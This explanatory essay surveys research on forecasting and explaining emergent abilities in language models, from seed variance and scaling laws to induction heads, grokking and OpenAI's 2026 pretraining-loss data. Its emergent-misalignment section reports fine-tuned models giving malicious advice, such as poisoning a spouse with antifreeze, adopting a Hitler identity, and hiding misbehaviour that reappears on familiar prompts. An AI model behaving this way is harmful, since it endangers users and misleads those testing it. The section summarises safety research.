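Both sides of this debate mostly compared one model at each size. A number called the seed sets a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models with different seeds and found that some acquired an ability while others of the same size did not.

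Researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that succeeded on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

An invented example shows why. Suppose successful models score 90% and the others score 0%.

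| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | Chance that one run misses the ability | Chance that three runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 9% | 0% | 90% | 73% |
| Medium | 30% | 27% | 0% | 70% | 34% |
| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% | 40% | 6% |
| Very large | 90% | 81% | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

The average score rises steadily with size, although no model of any size scores near 27% or 54%. A researcher who trains one model per size will quite likely see scores of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90% and report a jump between medium and large. At the small size, the researcher would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the ability at least once.

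Failures are just as easy to miss in a small number of runs. In one of Zhao and colleagues' settings, where models learned to count, about 25% of runs failed. At that rate, three runs would all succeed about 42% of the time, which would make the ability look reliable.

The addition models still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on whichever token each model found hardest, which cannot create an artificial threshold. They also reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 language models to random weights, then retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some copies of the half-billion-parameter version scored near zero on MMLU because they did not answer in the required format, while the rest scored at least as well as guessing. All the copies of a version three times larger did at least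 about as well as guessing. Training loss showed no such split across the 80 copies, so it is probably a poor guide to which kind of model a developer has.

The older idea of a threshold still partly holds. In the counting task, single-layer models never managed longer sequences, however wide they were. In the addition task, successful models first appeared at three layers, when most runs still failed. Some models therefore had the ability at sizes where a typical run would have suggested it was out of reach.

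These were small or partly retrained models, and the split appeared mainly near the threshold for a task. The largest commercial models are well past the threshold for three-digit addition, so retraining them would presumably give the same result nearly every time. Nobody knows whether the same is true for abilities at the edge of what they can do, because a developer can hardly afford to train its largest model dozens of times. If results split there too, even a perfect forecast could give only the probability that a particular model will have such an ability.

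### From forecasts of loss to forecasts of tasks

Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities, and larger models have kept reaching lower losses, so it is easy to forecast that the next much larger model will very likely do something earlier ones could not. Laboratories and governments would also like to know what the new ability will be and when it will appear.

Scaling laws for loss are the most successful forecasts in the field. A common form is

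loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and a developer estimates the other letters from smaller models. According to Wei and colleagues, such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Yet the details of how a scaling law is fitted can have expensive consequences. The best-known law of 2020 implied that developers should increase the size of their models much faster than the amount of data. Another, from 2022, implied that both should grow at the same rate, and that many existing models had been trained on too little data. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the results.

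Predicting task performance from loss is harder. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a reliable link between loss and performance. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

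Results on the same task could also differ between studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices. In another comparison, changing only the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. The researchers acknowledge that better methods might fix some of these problems. Their results come from only two research projects, so 39% is not a general success rate, but it is low enough that a developer should check each task before trusting a curve.

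Forecasts work much better once models have begun to show an ability. Snell and colleagues credit OpenAI with predicting some task scores from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Forecasting is difficult when every existing model still performs at chance on a task.

### Borrowing other people's models

Part of that difficulty comes from having too few models to compare. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by using about 100 models that others had already trained.

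Models from different developers turn computing power into ability with very different efficiency, so the researchers could not simply plot scores against computing power. They first looked at how 77 models did on standard benchmarks and found that a single underlying score explained nearly 80% of the variation between them. Three such scores explained about 97%. Within each family of models, the main score rose in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. Ruan and colleagues then related these scores to harder tasks by

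log-odds of success = α + β × S

where S is the underlying score. (With several scores, each has its own β.) This gives an S-shaped curve. If equal steps in S take the log-odds from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, success goes from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%. A researcher with models only at the first and third points would see a jump from 2% to 50%.

Several abilities that people had called emergent followed this shape once there were more points on the curve. Ruan and colleagues could use models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to predict how larger models would do. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a series of actions.

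GPT-4 already existed by then, so this was a test on results they had set aside, not a forecast of an unknown model. For a stricter test, they registered their fitted curves in advance and promised to check them against later models. The method also relies on new models having the same few underlying abilities as old ones. If every available model fails a task completely, there is almost nothing to fit the curve to.

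### Bringing an ability forward

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast abilities that no available model yet had. Their method uses fine-tuning, training a finished or half-finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models acquired an ability at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples made the ability appear earlier still.

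They fine-tuned many saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and recorded the loss at which the ability appeared for each number of examples D. They then fitted

loss at which the ability appears = C + k × (log D)^a

and set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which a model will manage the task without fine-tuning. Versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which the researchers had kept out of the fit, showed whether it was right.

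The method was right on all four tasks they tried, counting a forecast as correct if its error was below 0.1 nats (a nat is a unit of loss equal to about 1.44 bits). They then removed the more advanced copies from the fit to see how early the method would have worked. For MMLU, it gave a correct forecast from models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model that could do the task. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), but only 2.3 for CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from earlier copies failed, some by too much to fit on the graph. On GSM8K, one forecast failed narrowly even though an earlier one had succeeded.

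An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that Llama 2 could hardly solve at any size. They estimated that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters. By their conversion, that meant a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. If 0.15 nats corresponds to more than a fourfold increase in size, an error of 0.1 nats at that scale could make the forecast wrong by a factor of two or more. Nobody has been able to check the forecast, because Meta did not train a Llama 2 of that size.

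Still, this is the most direct test of forecasting when an ability will appear, and it worked at short range. A forecast that reaches models with four times as much computing power gives enough warning if a developer's next model uses three times as much, but not if it uses ten times as much. Someone also has to identify the task and collect examples of it. Snell and colleagues expect the method to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They also do not know why fine-tuning makes abilities appear earlier.

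### How much small experiments can show

It takes less compute to train very small models and extrapolate from them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) showed that poor tuning causes much of the erratic behavior that had led many researchers to rule out models with fewer than about 100 million parameters for this purpose. Before training, a developer chooses settings such as how much to change the weights at each step, and small models are much more sensitive to these choices than large ones.

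The team fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Training this many small models is feasible because compute grows with the square of model size if data grows at the same rate. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

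The researchers used the method on a design question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: where in a network to put the steps that keep its numbers in a stable range. The small experiments pointed to the arrangement that developers now use. But the curves alone would not have settled the question, because when the researchers fitted a separate value of E (the loss that no amount of scale removes) for each design, extrapolation eventually put the other design ahead. Estimates of E varied widely between independent sets of 128 runs, even when the curves agreed closely over the sizes tested. The extrapolation was also less than tenfold, from 34 million to 268 million parameters, and the largest commercial models are thousands of times bigger than the larger of those sizes.

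Their most useful finding for forecasting abilities is that models trained on the same data to the same loss have roughly the same abilities, whatever their size or design. A developer can therefore compare designs by loss alone, but anyone trying to foresee a dangerous ability also needs to know what models can do at each loss. This relationship doesn't hold if the training data change, and pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training.

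### Extending a trend

The simplest forecasting method is to plot scores against time and extend the line. It needs no information about how developers train their models, so outsiders can use it too. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six versions of this method on 38 existing models, fitting each version to some results and checking it against others. They then used a two-step version that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, and then its benchmark scores from that rating. Elo ratings are calculated from people's choices between competing models' answers.

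In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast results for the beginning of 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They expected 54% from a general-purpose agent set up with little effort and 87% from the best agents. Each forecast has a specific test, date and number, so it can be checked, unlike most predictions about AI. The gap between the two figures shows how much results depend on the software and instructions around a model. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method might be too cautious, because it left out gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

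Extending a trend cannot predict a jump, because a jump is a departure from the trend, but it provides a forecast that lets people recognise one. If a laboratory has recorded a forecast of 54% and then measures 90% under the same conditions, it knows that something needs explaining. Without a recorded forecast, people can easily decide afterwards that they expected the result.

### Tasks that nobody thought to test

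Each of these forecasts of abilities starts from a task that someone has already chosen. One way to choose tasks is to list those that current models fail. Wei and colleagues identified dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence. A laboratory could keep a similar list of tasks it considers dangerous and retest them whenever it trains a larger model.

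Such a list can include only what its writers have imagined. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. The model had these abilities before anyone tried to use them, and no curve fitted to the game's intended uses would have shown them.

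## How long unexpected AI behaviour has stayed unexplained

Players of AI Dungeon showed that GPT-3 could do things the game's makers had not planned for, but the players could not say where those abilities came from. Researchers have since looked inside models to explain several surprises of this kind. In three well-known cases, they took 4 to 21 months to propose an explanation, compared with 46 years for superconductivity in metals. These times don't measure what the explanations allow people to do, which also matters.

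Some explanations only describe what changes inside a model when a behaviour appears. Others also let researchers produce or remove the behaviour by altering the part of the model they have identified. The most useful kind would let a developer predict, before training a model, whether it would behave that way.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. GPT-2 had shown some in-context learning in 2019, but the ability attracted much more attention in GPT-3.

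On 8 March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They traced the ability to attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then mixes in information from those tokens in those proportions.

An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again.

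1. The earlier head has already copied information about each token into the position after it, so B's position contains a record that A came before.
2. The induction head compares the latest token with these records, finds the match and gives most of its weight to B.
3. It then raises the probability that B comes next.

This works even on random tokens, so the model cannot simply have memorised which tokens go together.

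Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot combine heads across layers to form induction heads, never gained much. The models also began to make mistakes that induction heads would explain. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter", they became worse at predicting "Potter" because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

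Two experiments tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning. In the first, the team changed the model design so that a single head could use information about the preceding token without help from another layer. One-layer models then learned from context, as the theory predicted. In the second, the team removed induction heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning disappeared.

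The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no such removal experiments for their full-scale models, and for some they had only about 15 copies saved during training. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found an induction head that also helped translate between English, French and German, but they could not work out how. They warned that other mechanisms might form at the same time and account for much of the ability.

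Later work made the explanation for small models more precise. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) confirmed that induction heads form just as the loss on a simple labelling task suddenly falls. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a simplified model, the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should make that time about four times as long.

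### Grokking

In January 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues reported in *Grokking* that small networks could switch abruptly from memorising to generalising, and that the switch came later when the networks had fewer training examples.

A year later Neel Nanda and four colleagues worked out what one such network was computing. They had trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network treated each number as an angle, so that adding numbers became turning around a circle. For example, 100 + 50 leaves a remainder of 37. A turn of 100/113 of a circle followed by one of 50/113 ends at the same place as a turn of 37/113. The network combined the two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

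cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

Here w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/113. The network then scored each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) for several values of w. Each cosine is highest when c is right.

The researchers could also see this circuit developing before the network's accuracy on new problems improved, so anyone who had known what to measure would have had some warning. The circuit grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and the sudden improvement came as training removed the weights that stored those answers.

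This explained what one network computed on one task, but not why generalisation comes so late in other cases. *Omnigrok* (2022) had already proposed a more general cause. When a network's weights are large, many settings fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data. Training finds one of these settings quickly, then moves slowly towards smaller weights that generalise. *Omnigrok* also produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker and needed an unusual set-up.

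Other proposals have followed. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) cites one paper on predicting grokking long before it happens and another that explains it by how efficient competing circuits are. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) cites later accounts based on data compression, the complexity of the network and the numerical stability of the calculations. Researchers had a very good explanation of one example of grokking within 12 months, but nearly five years after the first report they were still proposing general explanations.

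### Abilities that appear at random points in training

The networks that Nanda's team studied did only arithmetic. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) looked for sudden changes in ordinary language models. It used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved copies from throughout training. The models had 14, 31, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, and the ten models of each size differed only in their random seeds.

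In one task, the prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number. A model passed if it gave the missing number the highest probability of any token. All ten models with 160 million parameters eventually passed, as did all ten with 410 million, but some smaller models never did. Larger models acquired the ability earlier on average, though the timing varied widely even among models of the same size. In each successful model, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. That probability is a continuous measure, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create the jump. But the copies were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000 steps of training, so a rise that took several hundred steps would also look instantaneous.

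To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first copy that passed with the copy saved just before it. They ran the same prompt through both and recorded each head's attention pattern (the weights it gave to earlier tokens). They then put the later patterns into the earlier copy one head at a time, changing nothing else, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Finally, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together.

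This recovered most of the difference between the two copies. The earlier model therefore already had most of what the task required, but its heads were giving weight to the wrong tokens. No single head was enough. Of the important heads, one had learned to pick out the preceding token and another to find the matching place in the first string, much like the pair Olsson's team had described. The researchers saw similar results when models had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence had received something.

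Each of these main tests used a single prompt. On other prompts for the same task, the same model jumped at slightly different points in training. Across different copying prompts, the sets of important heads in the largest models overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The models therefore used some of the same heads for different prompts, but far from all of them.

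Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on puzzles where they knew it. In one puzzle, each output depended on whether an odd or even number of certain input bits were 1, and the model had to discover which bits mattered. When 8 of 16 bits mattered, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. With 32 input bits, models failed at almost every version except those where only one bit or all 32 mattered.

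The number of possible combinations may be the reason. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 from 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32. Models with more heads learned faster, perhaps because each head searches separately, which makes it more likely that one of them will find the right pattern. That would help explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier.

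This is strong evidence about the cause, but only for small models and simple tasks. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the same holds above a billion parameters or for more sophisticated abilities. Their patching method also needs attention patterns from a model that can already do the task, so it can bring out an ability a little early in an older copy but cannot reveal one that no model has yet acquired.

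### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit organisation, reported a surprise in a much larger model. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without any warning that the code was insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team began to suspect something when the model rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100.

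After researchers trained a model on insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to questions on unrelated subjects. It refused a request for a napalm recipe, but when told that a user had had enough of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger one. The researchers called this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to others emergent misalignment. The insecure code could not be the whole cause, because the effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

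OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offered an explanation on 18 June, about four months later. The full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to become active on a particular kind of text. From 2.1 million features, the team picked 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see its effect.

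The feature with the strongest control over misalignment was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggested that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad code strengthens the unpleasant ones because they make bad code more likely. The model would then show the rest of those characters' behaviour too.

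The feature also gave an early warning. It became noticeably more active when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models still scored zero on misalignment tests. Those tests detected misalignment only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for insecure code. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that such repairs can hide the problem. Their models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data.

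Several studies in 2026 supported the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had an unaltered 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one. Comparing the model's internal activity during the two readings identified a small set of patterns. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the unaltered model raised it to as much as 45.4%. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it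 may have prevented the fine-tuning from working at all.

Other researchers dispute this account. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern consistently, which would be odd if fine-tuning just switched on an evil character. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

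Li and colleagues also challenged the idea that one internal pattern lies behind all cases. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment pattern reduced the rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing from that same model the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found three attention heads that mattered in all three of their fine-tuned models. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Haseeb and Tahir's models had all learned from bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar patterns among models trained on advice. Nadaf did find a shared pattern that included code, but with a different model and method.

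Some of the evidence also depends on accidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice repaired a misaligned model, and that further bad advice could not misalign it again. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. They also found that an internal change earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment did not reliably accompany it.

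### What the explanations allow people to do

| Behaviour | First report to proposed explanation | What researchers can change | What they can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the prompt | May 2020 to March 2022 (21 months) | They can remove most of it from small attention-only models | Which simple designs will have it, and roughly when it will appear |
| Grokking | January 2022 to January 2023 (12 months) | They can disable the circuit in a network that adds numbers | No agreed rule for new tasks |
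| Sudden abilities in language models | 2022 to June 2026 (about 4 years) | They can bring a simple ability forward by one saved copy | Larger models acquire it earlier on average, but not when a given model will |
| Emergent misalignment | February to June 2025 (4 months) | They can increase or reduce it in several models | Which questions are most at risk, once they have chosen the training data |

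The third lag is four years if we count from the first broad survey of emergent abilities in 2022, but about 16 months from the discovery that the random seed can determine whether a model acquires such an ability.

In all four cases researchers can intervene, but they can predict much less. Li and colleagues' method can rank questions by risk before fine-tuning, but they reported results for whichever layer of each model gave the best correlation, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it would be on a new model. The persona account suggests that good behaviour should spread as well as bad, and OpenAI has since reported that rewarding beneficial traits improved a model's alignment more broadly. That result is encouraging, but developers can't use it to identify which harmless-looking data will cause trouble.

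Truthful AI trained a model on innocent facts about an unnamed person, such as a favourite soup and composer. The data would have passed even a thorough safety check, but the facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify itself as him. Truthful AI's director, Owain Evans, discussed the result with Zershaaneh Qureshi in a podcast interview recorded in mid-2026.

By the definition used here, emergent misalignment remains unexplained because specialists still disagree about its cause. Its lag so far is about 21 months. The four-month figure measures only how long it took someone to propose a plausible account and show that it could be used to change the behaviour.

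### Whether short lags carry over to the largest models

There are good reasons to think they could. The largest model in the table had the shortest lag. OpenAI had a useful account of misalignment in GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT in 2025, in less time than it took anyone to explain grokking in a tiny network. Olsson and colleagues also found that models of very different sizes went through the same change early in training and gained about the same amount from it. If large models contain the same mechanisms as small ones, researchers can work them out in small models, which takes less compute, before the explanations are needed.

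But Wang and colleagues point out that emergent misalignment was relatively easy to investigate. Someone had already found the behaviour, it appeared often, and another model could reliably detect it. The fine-tuning was brief, so they could compare two nearly identical models and expect the cause to be one of the biggest differences. A capability that develops over months of pretraining is harder to isolate. Developers can save copies of a model during training, as Pythia's did, but a very large model may learn many things between copies.

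Small models may not show the behaviour at all. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, stayed aligned after the same fine-tuning unless the researchers asked it for code. Baherwani and colleagues could study the role of chance because they had ten models of each size, and nobody can afford to train that many at the frontier. The cases are also famous partly because someone explained them. Very few of the emergent abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have an explanation nearly as complete as the one for adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113.

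An explanation is most likely to come quickly when a laboratory can reproduce a behaviour cheaply and compare models with and without it. Many surprises from fine-tuning may meet these conditions. A capability that first appears in a single, very expensive training run will probably take closer to the four years needed to trace simple abilities in small models than the four months needed for GPT-4o, and it may take longer.

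## The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

In 2026, pretraining loss in OpenAI's largest training runs began to fall several times faster than it had over the previous three years. This unexplained change was in loss rather than in a single new ability. OpenAI published the figures on 22 November, and by early December specialists had proposed several explanations but had not agreed on one.

### What OpenAI published

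OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models (models at the end of pretraining, before any reinforcement learning), starting with GPT-3.5, on one fixed sample of its own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that the calculation uses natural logarithms. The losses are therefore in nats, and e^(−loss) gives the typical probability of the right token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main losses.

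| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI linked to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", which OpenAI expects |

Small differences in loss compound with each token. On average, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives a 50-token passage about 1,800 times the probability that GPT-4 gives it, because its loss is 0.15 lower per token and e^(50 × 0.15) is about 1,800.

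According to Mowshowitz, the long flat stretch in pretraining loss after GPT-4 ended with GPT-5.3, followed by a large drop by GPT-6.2 and a further one in an unreleased internal model. The exception is GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025 that scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later. OpenAI had therefore already reached that level once by building a larger model.

### Two lines through about a dozen points

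Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a fit of two straight lines that meet at a break. With t as the date in years, the fit is

loss = a − b × t before the break

loss = a − b × t − c × (t − break date) after it

The best fit, which excludes the internal model, puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break (b) and about 0.156 per year after it (b + c), 7.1 times as fast.

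If loss follows a power law and a developer increases computing power by the same factor each year, loss should fall slightly less each year. A faster fall means that computing power grew faster than usual, that developers got more out of it, or that the measurement is flawed.

The two-line fit has four adjustable parameters, compared with two for a single line, and extra parameters always let a curve pass closer to the points. A commenter raised this objection in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum discussion of an earlier break. One remedy is to fit each curve to the earlier models only and test how well it predicts the later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for other measures of progress, then drops one model at a time to check whether a different curve performs best. OpenAI's series is short for such a test because the second line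 covers only nine months of releases.

The fall in loss looks much more certain than the ratio of the new rate to the old one. Over nine months, the old rate would have lowered loss by about 0.017 and the new rate by about 0.117. That gap of 0.10 is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the ratio is sensitive to small changes in the old rate, because the old rate is so close to zero. If the new rate is 0.156 a year, an old rate of 0.039 makes the acceleration fourfold and one of 0.016 makes it tenfold. METR gives about the same range, four to ten times depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

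The first line also averages two very different periods. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered loss by 0.08, about as much as that line falls in more than three years. METR plotted the models by release date, so February 2026 is when the product came out, which may be months after OpenAI found whatever improved it.

### Why capability indices showed no break

Scores on two indices that each combine many tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's MCI, did not start rising faster at about the time pretraining loss began falling faster. They should have if lower loss makes models more capable. The MCI comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

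On 5 December three METR researchers offered a possible reason. Techkoll reports that they think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A model that uses this text better can score higher even if its base model has hardly improved. Both indices let models vary how much they write, so their scores combine progress in the base model with progress in using output tokens.

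Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on capability and GPT-4o scored 127, although the two had nearly the same pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported a similar pattern at Anthropic.

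Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an index rose 15 points in 2025, with 2 from better base models and 13 from better use of output. If it rose another 15 in 2026, with 9 from base models and 6 from use of output, the index would still follow a straight line despite a large change in pretraining.

The weak point of this explanation is that one source of progress has to slow down just as the other speeds up. This would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI had moved staff and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. The indices may also have become less sensitive, since a test can't show faster progress once the best models nearly solve it. The rest of Kinniment and colleagues' title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

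Giving every model the same small allowance of output tokens would help test the METR researchers' idea. If they are right, the models' scores should still show a break. They published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than METR's reports.

### What might have made loss fall faster

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. A small sample matters less here because every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises the loss for all of them.

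OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If a model's total loss on a file is 910 nats, its loss per token is 0.91 when the file is split into 1,000 tokens and 0.96 when it is split into 950, even though the model predicts the file equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the curve understates progress in 2024 and makes the acceleration look sharper than it was. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it cannot have caused a fall that began in 2026.

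A change in training data could mislead people more seriously. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better without improving as much at other things. Patel and Han (2026) avoided comparing models by loss in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* because their models had learned from different data.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, makes it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact. Techkoll reports that METR concluded Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The companies used different text, so nobody can compare their loss levels directly. Something probably improved at both companies. OpenAI's curve may bend more sharply partly because its loss had been fairly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

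A LessWrong user, gw (2026), bases an explanation on that stall in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. gw suggests that the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then, once it had a method that worked, used computing power that was already available. Outsiders estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months, so there was time for another scale-up in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

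I think it would deserve that status if the public evidence were less thin. The evidence consists of a remark by an executive, an industry belief and a guess about which model is which. GPT-4.5 supports it indirectly, because it shows that lower loss was achievable a year before the break.

Better data is another possible explanation for the acceleration. Patel and Han trained small models that combined designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training data from each of those years. On a set of ten fairly easy tests, six years of better data gave the same improvement as using 12 times more computing power, and six years of better designs gave the same improvement as using 3.7 times more. The gains from data and design were mostly independent.

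These results show that data can matter a great deal, but not that it suddenly improved in early 2026. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may help large models less, since these models have the capacity to learn from almost everything. Their study did not cover synthetic data, which models generate to train other models.

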